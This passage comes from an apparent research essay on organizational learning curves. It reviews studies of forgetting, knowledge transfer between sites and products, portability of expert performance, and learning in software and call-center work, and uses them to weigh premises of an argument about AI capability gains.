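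Forgetting is hard to detect when production is steady, because recent experience and total experience rise together for a long time. Benkard notes that the same data might fit a 20% saving per doubling with no forgetting, or a 25% saving with 5% forgetting. In his data, allowing for forgetting lowered the progress ratio from 70%, his estimate for the first 112 planes, to about 64%. An ordinary learning curve can therefore underestimate how fast an organization learns, because it ignores what the organization forgets.

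Some of the differences are probably real. Benkard observed that researchers had by then found forgetting in aircraft manufacturing, shipbuilding and service franchises, which all relied heavily on labor, had high turnover and seemed to learn mainly through individual workers. He suggested that forgetting may matter less elsewhere, but had not tested this. The measure of performance may matter too. David and Brachet cite research showing that people lose speed sooner than accuracy, and that skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. Most studies of organizational forgetting measure speed or labor hours in this kind of work, so they may overstate how quickly other knowledge fades.

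I find the paramedic estimate the most convincing of those that show a loss, because David and Brachet could follow individuals and because dispatchers didn't choose crews by skill. The shipyard estimate of 0.75 is the least reliable, since more detailed records from the same yards suggest little or no forgetting.

### Storage and the world

A retention rate combines at least four kinds of loss: people leave, skills fade, records disappear and knowledge goes out of date. The first three are losses of storage, meaning the organization no longer has something it once knew. When knowledge goes out of date, the organization may still have all of it, but the work has changed.

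One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving a company back exactly the people, skills and files it had a year ago. If its performance on today's work would recover, it had a storage problem. For example, if Lockheed had rehired everyone it laid off, its older planes might have taken fewer hours to build, but nobody would have learned how to build the new fuselage.

The causes also affect each other. David and Brachet point out that when technology changes, a veteran's departure hurts a company less, because some of what the veteran knew was already obsolete. Poor records make both turnover and fading skills more damaging, since newcomers have nothing to consult and existing workers cannot refresh their memories.

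Organizations can also lose more than skills. According to Easterby-Smith and Lyles, individuals may forget technical knowledge, groups may lose abilities that no member had alone, and whole organizations may forget why they set up a particular system.

Few of the estimates separate storage losses from obsolescence. The 38% of the loss that David and Brachet attribute to paramedics who stayed could include both fading skills and changes in equipment or treatment. They also found that each day since a paramedic's last trauma call added about one second to the next trip. The job changes little in a day, so at least part of the 38% was probably fading skill.

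The remedies differ as well. Better pay may keep people from leaving, and refresher training may keep their skills from fading. A remedy for turnover can also make skills fade faster. Flexible schedules, for example, might persuade paramedics to stay but allow longer gaps between calls. Neither retention nor refresher training helps when the old knowledge no longer applies, because workers then have to learn something new and perhaps stop doing what used to work.

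The benefit of better storage depends on the split between the two kinds of loss. Suppose an organization keeps 96% of its stock each month, as Benkard estimated Lockheed did. At steady output, its stock levels off at 25 months of output. If the whole loss is a storage problem, perfect storage, which exact copying might give an AI, would remove this ceiling. But if half the loss comes from changes in the world, perfect storage would raise retention only to about 98%. The ceiling would then double to 50 months of output, which on an 80% curve would reduce long-run unit cost by 20%.

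## How well knowledge moves between sites

Even perfect storage at one plant does nothing for a company's other plants unless they can use what is stored. The argument for a capability jump needs lessons from one workplace to help in another, which is its fourth premise. To test this for organizations, researchers add other sites' experience to the learning curve. A site's effective experience becomes

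E = Q(own) + θ × Q(others)

where Q(own) is the site's cumulative output and Q(others) is the cumulative output of all the other sites together. The transfer coefficient θ is how much one unit of another site's experience is worth, compared with one unit of the site's own. If θ is 1, it makes no difference which site produced a unit. If θ is 0, every site learns alone.

Suppose many sites have equal experience and are all on an 80% curve. Each site's unit cost then falls to the following shares of what it would be if the site learned alone:

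| Transfer coefficient (θ) | 1,000 sites | 1,000,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 46% | 5.2% |
| 0.001 | 80% | 11% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Even poor transfer is valuable in a large enough group. A million sites with θ at 0.001 do as well as a thousand with perfect transfer. On these figures, the fourth premise hardly matters once there are enough learners, as long as θ isn't zero.

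A θ of 0.5 could mean two things. Every lesson might be half as useful at other sites, which is what the formula assumes. Or half the lessons might be fully useful everywhere and the rest useful only where they were learned. Suppose half of a site's cost depends on general knowledge that transfers perfectly, and the other half on local knowledge, such as the quirks of its machines and customers. With a thousand sites, the general half falls to 11% of its single-site level and the local half stays the same, so the total cost is about 55% of the single-site level. The formula with θ at 0.5 gives 14%. With a million sites, the total would still be 51%.

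Most studies of firms estimate a single θ from a fairly small number of sites. They are a poor guide to what would happen with a million sites, because the two possibilities look much more alike when there are few sites.

### Shipyards and pizza stores

Transfer is hard to detect when sites grow together. If 13 shipyards always had equal output, each yard's effective experience would be (1 + 12θ) times its own, and its unit cost would follow

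log y = log a − b log(1 + 12θ) − b log Q

The term containing θ is constant, so its effect would look like a lower cost for the first ship. To estimate θ, researchers need sites that open at different times or grow at different rates.

Argote, Beckman and Epple, who estimated how quickly the Liberty shipyards lost what they had learned, also looked for transfer of knowledge between them. The yards opened at different times, and those that opened later started out more productive than the early ones had. But once a yard was open, it gained nothing measurable from ships that other yards built. This is surprising because the yards were all building the same ship and a central agency oversaw the program.

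The advantage of opening late is less certain than it sounds, since it appears only in the monthly data. Thompson's archival work also suggests that late yards may have had an advantage because they started with better equipment. But officials may have chosen that equipment because of what happened at the earlier yards, in which case knowledge did move, through cranes and layouts. The lack of later transfer is also hard to interpret, because the other estimates from these yards changed so much when better records were used.

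Shared ownership seems to matter a lot to whether knowledge moves between sites. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. The stores were all franchises of one corporation but had ten different owners. The researchers found knowledge transfer between stores with the same owner but none between stores with different owners.

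An owner can tell all her managers about a better way to prepare for a Friday night, and she profits if they use it. She has less reason to tell a competitor across town. The corporation presumably wanted all its stores to do well, but it didn't manage to spread what they learned from day to day. Darr and colleagues also found that the stores' knowledge depreciated rapidly, so a store may lose a lesson before other stores learn it if it spreads slowly.

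Boundaries of this kind limit the size of the pool. The average owner had 3.6 stores. If lessons moved perfectly among an owner's stores and not at all beyond them, then on an 80% curve each store's cost would fall to about 66% of what it would be if the store learned alone. If all 36 stores shared their lessons, it would fall to 32%.

### Rival chipmakers

Makers of memory chips seem to learn from one another much more than the pizza franchisees did. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) uses data on quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips. Its measure of a firm's experience includes the firm's own output, the output of other firms in its country and the output of firms abroad, with separate transfer coefficients for the two outside groups.

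The coefficients averaged 0.28 for firms in the same country and 0.32 for firms abroad, a difference too small to be meaningful. A firm therefore learned more than three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another firm. But its rivals together made far more chips, so most of a typical firm's effective experience came from them. With 18 equal firms (about the average number making each generation) and θ at 0.3, a firm has 6.1 times the experience it would have alone. On an 80% curve, which is close to what Irwin and Klenow found, its costs fall to 56% of what they would be if it learned alone, compared with 39% if transfer were perfect.

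Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from market prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition. Their results depend on how strongly demand is assumed to respond to price, and within the range they tried, the average coefficient for firms abroad varied from 0.23 to 0.40. Their first method gave estimates of transfer too imprecise to be much use, so they added a simplifying assumption. They note that if it is wrong, the coefficients are probably too high.

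A bigger worry is that outside progress, such as better machines from equipment suppliers, would make the firms seem to be learning from each other's output. Irwin and Klenow added a time trend to allow for this, and the average coefficients stayed just below 0.3. But for the one-megabit chip, the estimates of both learning and transfer fell almost to zero.

They couldn't tell how the knowledge moved, either. Engineers may have changed jobs or traded information. Firms in joint ventures seemed to learn no more from their partners than from anyone else, although the data on this were poor.

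Irwin and Klenow had no figures for individual plants, so they could not measure how much better knowledge moves within a firm than between firms. They quote two conflicting accounts of transfer within firms. Kimura, in a book on the Japanese industry, thought that lessons moved only partly between plants because yields often depended on conditions at a particular plant. Engineers at IBM wrote in 1982 that their plants shared every advance almost at once. The German plant at Sindelfingen and the American one at Burlington regularly compared what was spoiling their chips, and yields rose at both.

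The IBM engineers were describing their own work, so their account is probably somewhat optimistic. Still, it shows that sharing required both plants to measure each source of lost yield in the same way, and people on both sides to keep studying the differences. A company that does this is paying for a higher θ, just as it pays for process research. Some loss of knowledge may be unavoidable. Hatch and Mowery argue in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that part of what engineers learn while developing a chip process is specific to the place where they develop it, and is lost when the process moves.

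### From one product to the next

A lesson may also have to move between products, which can be difficult even at a single site. Lockheed's experience with its older L-1011s was only partly useful for the shorter version, and the first shorter plane took 25% more labor. Benkard's estimated learning curve predicts that increase if about 70% of the experience still applied, assuming the new version was not inherently harder to build.

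Transfer between generations of memory chips was usually much weaker. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation made a worthwhile difference to the next in only two of seven cases. Consistent with this, when the 64K chip arrived, seven firms that hadn't made its predecessor entered the market successfully, and five established firms left.

Egelman and colleagues found far more transfer at the hardware factory, where five generations of the main product overlapped. In a new generation's first year, a unit of experience with older generations was worth about three units of experience with the new one. This estimate of θ is imprecise and statistically compatible with 1. They detected no further transfer after the first year. At the shipyards, too, the benefit of others' experience came at the start.

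Managers at the factory told Egelman and colleagues that the company had deliberately used its experience with early product generations to develop better production methods for later ones. Hardly any knowledge moved from newer products to older ones. One manager explained that the company concentrated its improvement work on the newer products, where engineering effort yielded more and fewer customers had to approve a change.

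Experience with the main product also had no measurable benefit for the factory's other products, which used the same scientific principles but differed in size, shape and purpose. The main product itself came in 1,139 versions, and 10% more versions per unit shipped went with about 2% less output from the same workforce. Egelman and colleagues didn't estimate how well lessons moved from one version to another, so the lower output may come from constant switching as much as from poor transfer. Still, the result suggests that small differences between jobs can matter even in a factory that handles large differences between product generations well.

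In after-sales service, lessons have to move both between sites and between products. *Cross-Site and Cross-Generation Knowledge Transfer in High-Tech After-Sales Service* (Zijlstra, Alblas and Langerak) uses ten years of weekly data on machine downtime from a company in the semiconductor industry, whose 30 service sites around the world maintained five generations of machines. Experience at one site reduced downtime at others, and experience with one generation reduced downtime for later ones, though by less the further apart in time the generations were. But sites working on older machines gained nothing from other sites' experience with newer ones.

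The study by Zijlstra and colleagues is the best evidence here that distant workplaces can learn from each other after they have opened. It covers skilled repair work, which is closer than riveting hulls to many of the jobs that AI might do. The sites had a single owner and worked on identical machines, advantages that the pizza franchisees did not fully share. The company they studied funded the research, but Zijlstra and colleagues also report a result that is awkward for the company, which is that introducing new machines disrupted learning across sites about the old ones.

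### Why good practices don't spread

Units that do the same work within a company often perform very differently. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, writes that he frequently found one unit performing twice as well as a comparable one, and sometimes ten times as well. If knowledge moved freely inside a firm, gaps like these should close.

When a practice doesn't transfer well between units, managers usually blame motivation. They say the unit with the better method doesn't want to give up its advantage, and the other unit rejects anything it didn't invent. Szulanski tested this against other explanations by studying 122 transfers of best practices within eight companies, including AT&T Paradyne, Chevron and Rank Xerox. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that supplied the practice, the unit that received it and a third party, and he got 271 back.

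He combined several measures of how difficult a transfer had been into one score, and nine possible barriers into another. He chose the weights that made the two scores correlate as closely as possible. The correlation was 0.87, and the weights show how much each barrier contributed:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The recipient lacks the knowledge to absorb the practice | 0.53 |
| Nobody is sure why the practice works | 0.34 |
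| The two units have a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| The recipient is unmotivated | 0.18 |
| The wider organization is unsupportive | 0.10 |
| The practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| The recipient doesn't consider the source reliable | 0.09 |
| The source is unmotivated | 0.05 |
| The recipient is poor at keeping new practices going | −0.25 |

The three largest barriers to transfer all concern knowledge in some way. The first is a recipient that knows too little related to the practice, since it absorbs a practice by relating it to what it already knows. The second is that nobody knows why the practice works, so the recipient can't tell which parts it can safely leave out. The third is a poor relationship between the sites, which makes it harder for people to go back and ask questions. They may have to do that many times if much of the knowledge is unwritten.

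Szulanski concludes that units fail to learn from each other more because they don't know how than because they don't want to. This may understate the role of motivation. A poor relationship could easily be a motivational problem, since people who dislike each other make communication laborious. Respondents may also have found it easier to say that a practice was confusing than to admit they hadn't wanted it, although asking third parties helps correct for this.

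The sample is a more serious limitation, because the companies all considered such transfers a priority and Szulanski found few that had been abandoned. His results therefore explain why some transfers are harder than others once a company has committed to them. Lack of motivation could still be the main reason most transfers never start, as it may have been among the pizza franchisees. The main analysis also used only 87 complete questionnaires, and Szulanski suspects that only the three largest weights are stable.

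The negative weight at the bottom of the table is odd because it means that units that were worse at holding on to new practices had less difficulty with transfers. Szulanski attributes this to surveying people only four to eight months after they had started using the new practice. At that stage, a unit that is good at keeping its routines is mostly keeping its old ones, which it has to unlearn.

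This might explain why transfer so often works best at the start. A new shipyard or product generation has few routines to dismantle and can adopt a complete set of tools and methods at once. An established site has to fit each borrowed lesson into its existing system. If this explanation is right, θ is high when a site opens and falls as the site develops its own habits, but the usual formula uses a single fixed value.

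### Copying the whole plant

Intel avoids many of these difficulties with a policy it calls Copy Exactly. A plant that adopts a new process copies the equipment, settings and procedures of the plant that developed it all at once, including details that nobody has shown to matter. Engineers can't know which differences are harmless in a process with about a thousand interacting settings, so they try to avoid them all.

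Exact copying lets a plant reproduce what works elsewhere without understanding why it works. It also makes later lessons easier to share. If two plants are the same, a setting that raises yield at one will probably raise it at the other, and if their yields differ, engineers have far fewer possible causes to check. Companies can also send experienced people with the equipment, although they may not perform as well in a new place.

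The policy makes local adaptation harder. An engineer who finds a better setting can't adopt it at her plant alone, because the plant would then no longer match the others. She has to get the other plants to adopt it too, or give up the improvement. Where local conditions differ, such as the water supply or workforce skills, a faithful copy may be worse than a plant designed for its location. Plants that all work the same way also won't discover different improvements by chance.

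Franchise chains face a similar choice, and departing from the template looks risky for them. According to *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, research by Winter and colleagues found that outlets that lapsed from the standard routines were much more likely to fail. Some of those outlets may have cut corners because they were already in trouble, so the lapses may not have caused all the failures.

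Copying also takes up managers' time, so rapid copying can weaken the routines that a chain is trying to spread. The same paper uses ten years of monthly data from a large American franchise chain with thousands of outlets. In areas where the chain opened new outlets faster, existing outlets followed the required routines less closely. The paper's explanation is that the same area managers have to set up new outlets and inspect old ones. A district manager at Hardee's, a fast-food chain, estimated that opening one restaurant had taken over half her time for several weeks. The effect was weaker in areas whose managers had more experience with outlets that broke the rules, so managers can learn to do both jobs.

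One compromise is to copy first and adapt later. Once a new plant matches the original's results, its engineers have a reliable baseline for judging whether a change helps. If they adapt the process from the first day, they can't tell whether a poor result comes from the change or from a mistake in the copying.

The balance also depends on the number of sites. Suppose that adapting each plant to its location would cut costs by 10% but leave the plants too different to learn from one another, while exact copying would raise θ from 0 to 0.1. On an 80% curve, two equally experienced plants would save only 3% by copying, so adapting would be better. Ten plants would save 19% by copying. The two approaches break even at about five plants, and each additional plant makes copying more attractive, unless local conditions differ so much that the shared lessons stop applying.

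## Whether expert performance moves with the expert

When a practice is hard to copy between sites, a company can move an employee who already knows it or hire someone who does from a rival. This helps only if the person performs as well in the new place. Portability is the share of their performance that a person keeps after changing employers. A salesperson who brings in $1 million a year at one firm and $800,000 at the next has a portability of 80%.

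Part of an experienced person's ability is general skill, which is useful at any employer. A stock analyst who can spot trouble in a company's accounts can do so anywhere. Firm-specific skill, such as knowing how to get figures out of one bank's database, is worth little elsewhere, however well she remembers it. She may also have skill that depends on particular colleagues. If she and one of the bank's salespeople have learned to work together to explain her reports to clients, that skill helps her at a new bank only if the salesperson comes too.

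A mover also leaves behind things that were never skills of hers, such as a good assistant or the bank's name on her reports.

### Surgeons with more than one hospital

Most people work for one employer at a time, so researchers have to compare their performance before and after a move. Some heart surgeons operate at several hospitals during the same period, which allows a cleaner comparison. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) found that the quality of surgeons' work at a hospital improved significantly with the number of procedures they had recently done there, but not with the number they had done elsewhere, according to the abstract quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009).

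Suppose a surgeon does 150 operations a year at one hospital and 50 at another. If her recent experience were fully portable, she would benefit from all 200 operations at both hospitals. Taken literally, the result means she benefits from only 50 at the second. The transfer coefficient between the two hospitals is close to zero, even though the same person works at both.

That is probably too literal, because an effect can be too small to detect without being zero. The finding also covers only recent practice. A surgeon who starts at a new hospital still has her training and earlier experience, so most of her performance may carry over even if her latest improvement doesn't. And surgeons may take more of their patients to the hospital where their operations go best, which would make volume look more useful than it is.

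Huckman and Pisano offer preliminary evidence that surgeons become familiar with a particular hospital's assets, which could include staff as well as equipment. A later study, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, follows 71 surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new heart operation appeared. Experience with the exact procedure improved their performance more than experience with related ones did, but its benefits carried over less to other hospitals.

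### Star analysts who changed banks

Stock analysts, who write reports for investors, seem likely to maintain most of their performance when they change banks, because they usually stay in the New York area, cover the same industry and serve the same clients. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria found that 85% of the people they interviewed on Wall Street thought an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer.

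Their data cover 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. An analyst counted as a star if the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked them among the top four in an industry in any of those years. In 1996, fewer than 5% of all analysts had a ranking.

In the year after a move, 46% of the stars did poorly. Groysberg and colleagues put the average fall in performance at about 20%, and report that the stars had not returned to their old level even five years later. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda published a fuller analysis in 2008, *Can They Take It With Them?*, which also found an immediate decline that lasted at least five years. But the decline depended heavily on where the star went:

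| Move | Share of moves | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | Largest decline |
| Between banks with similar capabilities | 57% | Lower for two years |
| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | No significant decline |

Stars who brought team members with them also had no significant decline, while those who moved alone did particularly badly.

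The 2004 article leaves it unclear whether the 20% fall is the average for all movers or only for the 46% who did poorly. If it is only for the 46%, and the others stayed level, the average for all movers would be about 9%. In either case, the lasting fall must be much smaller than 20% on average. From the third year, stars who had moved between similar banks did as well as analysts who had not moved, so most of the remaining gap must come from the quarter who moved down. Those analysts would have to have lost about 80% of their performance to keep the overall average at 20%.

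The pattern makes sense given the different things a mover can lose. Skill that depends on colleagues survives if the colleagues come along. A mover can replace firm-specific skill by learning how the new bank works, which seems to take about two years. But learning can't make up for having fewer resources. One star who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get a company to give him information that his old assistant could have obtained in less than an hour.

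Groysberg and colleagues also cite research on 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. Managers who move do not necessarily lose 70% of their performance, because the new institution contributes too.

### Drilling rigs and oil companies

Two companies that work together can also learn things that are useful only to that pair. In the Texas oil industry, producers such as ExxonMobil design wells and hire drilling companies to drill them. A producer often puts its own supervisor on the rig, and he and the rig's foreman have to solve problems together, such as a pipe stuck in the hole.

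In *Learning by Drilling*, Kellogg (2009) matched the state's well records to weekly reports from a drill-bit maker, whose sales staff noted where each rig was and which producer had hired it. The matched data cover 19,059 wells drilled from 1991 to 2005 by 1,339 rigs for 704 producers. The average well took 23 days.

The expected reduction in drilling time was about 10% for a rig that worked with one producer for a year and 3.9% for a rig that frequently changed producers. For the average well, the additional learning from working together saved 3.8% of the drilling time, or about $9,700. Kellogg (2011), the published version, also concludes that rigs cannot take all of their gains to another producer.

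Kellogg also estimated what a rig keeps when it moves. After a year with the same producer in the same oilfield, it is about 10% more productive than a rig with no experience. If it then changes producers, the advantage drops to about 3%, and if it changes fields, to about 4%. The rig therefore keeps only 30% to 40% of what it learned but about 94% of its performance. As with the paramedics, losing most of the learning does little harm where experience adds little in the first place. (These estimates become too imprecise to tell apart when Kellogg compares each combination of rig, producer and field only with itself.)

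The data show which firms worked together but not which people. Crew members stay with a rig for about a year on average, and foremen often stay much longer. If the learning happens between the foreman and the supervisor, the data probably understate how much it matters to keep those two together.

Firms also keep some knowledge from spreading on purpose. Producers sometimes write confidentiality clauses into their contracts so that crews can't pass on what they learned about a field. Kellogg found no measurable learning between producers in the same field, and people in the industry told him that producers had little reason to help a neighbor drawing on the same oil.

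He suggests that broken partnerships could also explain part of the organizational forgetting that others found in shipyards and aircraft plants. That is plausible, but his own estimate of forgetting was too imprecise to test it.

### Who moves, and when

People who change employers are not a random sample. A star may leave because her work has started to suffer, or rivals may bid for her just after her best year. If luck contributed to that year, she would probably have done worse in the next one wherever she worked. Comparing her with stars who stayed corrects for this only if they had been equally lucky. Selection can also hide a fall in performance caused by the move, since people prefer jobs where they expect to do well.

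The analyst studies are the most vulnerable to this problem. An analyst who leaves one of the biggest banks for a small one may have had few other offers, in which case her performance may have started to decline before she moved. Stars who leave with their teams may belong to unusually good teams, and a bank that hires a whole team probably also gives it more support.

Kellogg has a better answer. Only 12.8% of terminations were followed within four weeks by the same producer hiring another rig, so most contracts apparently ended because the producer had no more wells to drill, not because the rig had disappointed it. He also compared each pair of firms with itself over time, which removes any fixed advantage that made two firms a good match from the start. The learning exponent for shared experience hardly changed, falling from 0.025 to 0.023. The surgeon study avoids part of the problem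 because it doesn't depend on anyone changing jobs.

Some moves in professional sport have outside causes. *Human Capital Reallocation Across Firms* uses relegation battles in English football's Premier League, where the worst clubs each season drop to a lower division. After relegation, the more productive players moved to more productive clubs and maintained their long-term productivity. This is evidence that moving does not in itself permanently reduce productivity, though a temporary fall is still possible. The result also resembles that for the analysts who moved to better banks, whose performance didn't decline significantly either.

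*Initial Match and Career Outcomes* (Casas-Arce, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) uses the American football draft to test whether a good first employer makes a lasting difference. The draft assigns new players to teams, and its rules send players of similar ability to teams of different quality. The quality of a player's first team had no substantial effect on several measures of performance. Players evidently don't take much with them from a strong first team, perhaps because good teams teach them little or because what they teach is useful only there.

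### Votes, forecasts and profits

The analysts' rankings come from a vote, so a fall in rank could reflect a loss of reputation without any loss of skill. *Institutional Investor* asks money managers to score analysts on six criteria, which include accessibility and service as well as stock selection, and gives larger firms more weight. An analyst with a weaker sales force may reach fewer voters, so her ranking could drop even if her forecasts stayed as accurate as before.

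Groysberg and colleagues reply that ranked analysts make more accurate and more frequent forecasts than unranked ones, and that their reports move stock prices more. This shows that the rankings contain information about skill, but not that an analyst who slips from first to third after a move has become worse at forecasting.

*Starstruck* avoids relying on the vote by measuring how profitable analysts' recommendations were between 1996 and 2007. When a star joined a bank, the recommendations of analysts already there became less profitable, and the decline was larger when the star had a stronger ranking history. The proposed reason is that the bank shifts resources to the star. If so, losing support harms an analyst's work as well as their reputation, even if they haven't moved. But according to Groysberg and colleagues, banks usually hired stars when their own share prices were lagging,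 so some of these research departments may already have been in trouble.

Reputation is much less of a worry in the drilling study, because a producer's opinion of a rig may affect what the producer pays but can't make the rig drill faster.

### Punters and receivers

Some expertise transfers well to a new team. MIT ILP's *Star Power* describes how Groysberg, Sant and Abrahams compared star wide receivers and punters in the National Football League who changed teams with those who did not. A wide receiver has to be in the right place when the quarterback throws, so he depends on timing that the two practice together. A punter kicks the ball downfield with much less help. According to Roberto (2014), receivers who moved declined by more than their age would explain, while punters who moved did not decline.

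The punters also help test for selection. If teams generally let players go just before they got worse, punters who moved should have declined too. Teams might have different reasons for letting receivers go, but interaction with teammates is the simpler explanation for the receivers' decline.

Networks outside the firm also seem to help. IESE Insight reports that female stars often kept thriving after a move, unlike their male colleagues, because they relied more on contacts outside their employer. In oil drilling, where much knowledge is local, a producer's experience in other fields still helped about half as much as its experience in the field it was drilling.

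### A duplicate arrives at a rival bank

Suppose someone made an exact copy of a star analyst. The original stays in her job, and the copy starts work at a rival bank with all her memories.

Even with perfect memory, the duplicate would undergo the usual fall in performance, because the analysts in the study also remembered how to do their work when they changed jobs, and their performance still fell.

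Duplicating an analyst and moving the copy to another firm would remove the part of the measured fall that comes from selection. The experimenter could pick the analyst and the date at random, and the original would be an ideal comparison, with the same talent and the same luck up to the moment of copying. If the measured fall came entirely from stars leaving at their peak, the original and the copy would go on performing equally well. The evidence from surgeons makes that unlikely. A surgeon who operates at two hospitals in the same week is the nearest real equivalent of a duplicate, and practice at one hospital did not detectably improve results at the other.

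At a bank with similar capabilities, the duplicate would probably do worse than the original for about two years. She would have to learn the bank's systems, and its salespeople would have to learn when to trust her. She would also be without her old colleagues, who would still be working with the original. At a weaker bank, the gap could last five years or more, because she would also lack the data and the assistants. At a stronger bank, there might be no gap.

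An exact duplicate would arrive with all of the original's memories and habits, and some of these might even get in the way. Groysberg and colleagues argue that stars are slow to give up methods that made them successful, and *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* found that surgeons learned more slowly from their experience when they also had experience from other hospitals.

Her ranking would be a poor measure of any of this, because clients would be choosing between two analysts with the same ideas and only one could come first. Forecast accuracy would be better.

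The rival could also duplicate her team. The results for analysts who moved with colleagues suggest that this would prevent much of the fall in her performance, because the members would already know how to work together. They would still need time to learn the new bank's systems, and they would not have the old bank's database or access to companies.

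## Learning curves in software, call centers and other knowledge work

Most of the learning curves so far come from factories and shipyards, but companies mainly use AI for office work, such as writing software and answering customers. A progress ratio from an airframe plant may be a poor guide to these jobs, where improvement is much harder to measure.

### Work without standard units

The learning-curve formula assumes that units of output are much alike, which is roughly true of B-17s but not of software fixes. A programmer may fix one fault by changing a single word and then spend a week on the next, yet each adds one to a count of fixed faults. Counting lines of code is no better, since good programmers often solve a problem by deleting code.

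Companies also tend to give people harder work as they improve, which can hide the learning completely. Suppose a call center agent needs 10 minutes for an easy call and 30 for a hard one, and a fifth of her calls are hard. Her average is 14 minutes. A year later she needs 20% less time for both kinds, but half of her calls are now hard, so her average rises to 16 minutes.

Quality is harder to record than speed. In *Service times in call centers*, Gans, Liu and colleagues (2010) found a surprising number of calls shorter than 15 seconds in a bank's records. Some may be measurement errors, but agents may also have been hanging up on customers, which would make the agents look very productive.

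Even people who worked on a project may not know what lessons to draw from it. Jørgensen and Sjøberg argue in *The Importance of NOT Learning from Experience* that software projects frequently provide too little information for valid conclusions. A team that misunderstands why a project finished late may do worse on the next one, despite having more experience.

### Programmers and their teams

Despite these problems, software developers seem to have learning curves. Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa (2007), in *Learning from Experience in Software Development*, used more than 14 years of records on one large telecommunications product, starting when its development began. Their unit of work was the modification request, which asks for a change to the software. They compared experience with the same system, with related systems and with unrelated ones.

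When one developer handled a request alone, experience with that system raised productivity the most. For work by groups and whole units, experience with related systems mattered more, probably because a change that needs several people often affects several systems, and somebody has to understand how they fit together. Experience with unrelated systems helped least at every level.

That last result counts against the idea that one AI would become superhuman by learning every job at once. Lessons from unrelated systems were worth less than lessons from closer ones, even though the unrelated systems were software for the same product, written at the same company. Jobs like accounting and nursing have far less in common than those systems did.

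Variety can still be useful to an individual. Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009), in *A Matter of Balance*, concluded that a mix of specialization and variety worked best for programmers who maintain existing software. Specializing gives them more practice at one task and wastes less time on switching, while varied work teaches them things that may apply elsewhere. Varied experience seems especially useful when plans change. *Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams* found that projects at an Indian software services firm coped better with changes to the task when individual team members were less specialized.

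Software companies regularly break up teams and form new ones, so a team's experience depends on how much its members have worked together as well as on their individual years of work. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, studied teams at Wipro, in Bangalore, and measured familiarity as the average number of times team members had worked with each other before. The data covered 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees, according to *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (2015). Teams with more familiarity performed better. Members' years in their current role also helped, but their years at the firm had no consistent relation to performance.

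Familiarity and individual experience can grow at very different rates. Suppose a company has 1,000 programmers and assigns them at random to new teams of ten every three months. After five years, each programmer has worked on 20 projects, but any two programmers have worked together only about 0.2 times on average. If the company had kept the teams together, every pair of teammates would have worked together 20 times. A measure of individual experience alone would not distinguish the two cases.

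Familiarity may be partly a result of performance, since managers may keep good teams together. But *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, a study of three years of projects at a large Indian software firm, found that familiarity helped significantly more when people had worked together at the same location than from different ones. Managers would want to keep a successful team together in either case, so some of the benefit probably comes from working side by side.

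### Loan applications and building designs

Processing loan applications is closer to factory work, because the steps repeat and a computer records each one. In *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, Staats and Gino analyzed two and a half years of these records from a Japanese bank. Workers were more productive within a single day if they concentrated on one task, but those who had done a variety of tasks became more productive over many days.

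Switching tasks slows workers at first, while the benefit of broader experience comes later. A manager who judged each day's output separately would keep everyone specialized and never see that benefit. For the same reason, an AI developer that tested a system only on its current task could underestimate how much the system gains from different kinds of work.

The result that most favors a capability jump comes from an architectural engineering firm. Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks analyzed seven years of its projects in *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services*. They found a learning curve and virtually no loss of knowledge, while the ambulance companies lost knowledge rapidly. The firm also learned faster as it gained experience, whereas on a standard curve each doubling of experience saves the same percentage.

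An engineering firm keeps drawings and calculations from old projects, which might explain why it forgets so little. As the collection grows, a new project is also more likely to resemble an old one. But the savings from reusing old designs should level off once most new projects have a close match.

Outside progress could also look like accelerating learning on a plot of hours against experience. Suppose better design software cuts a firm's hours per project by 3% a year, experience has no effect, and the firm completes the same number of projects every year. Each doubling of its experience then takes twice as long as the last, so if hours fall by 3% during one doubling, they fall by 6% during the next and 11% during the one after.

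If the acceleration is real, it is an important exception to the pattern in factories. But at steady output, the cumulative total doubles fewer than three times between the end of the first year and the end of the seventh, too few to show whether the acceleration would continue.

### How fast call center agents improve

Call centers record thousands of short tasks for each worker. Gans and colleagues used data from March 2001 to October 2003 from a bank with four call centers in the northeastern United States. They fitted the standard learning curve to one agent's calls, leaving out the first two weeks. Call time fell by 8.3% with each doubling of the number of calls, a progress ratio of about 92%. The curve implies that by the agent's 11,500th call, calls took about 29% less time than at the end of those first two weeks.

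The trend explained only half a percent of the variation in call length. Customers' questions differ so much that one call is almost no evidence of whether an agent has improved, and the effect becomes visible only over thousands of calls.

Gans and colleagues then followed 129 agents who appeared to be new to the work. Some got faster throughout their time at the bank, and some never did. Most sped up, slowed down for weeks and then resumed improving, so there was no common date at which agents leveled off. The researchers tried two formulas in which an agent's speed approaches a limit, but a flexible curve that followed each agent's recent record predicted the next day's speed more reliably. Gans and colleagues cite an older report in which directory assistance operators at AT&T got faster for their first 12 to 18 months.

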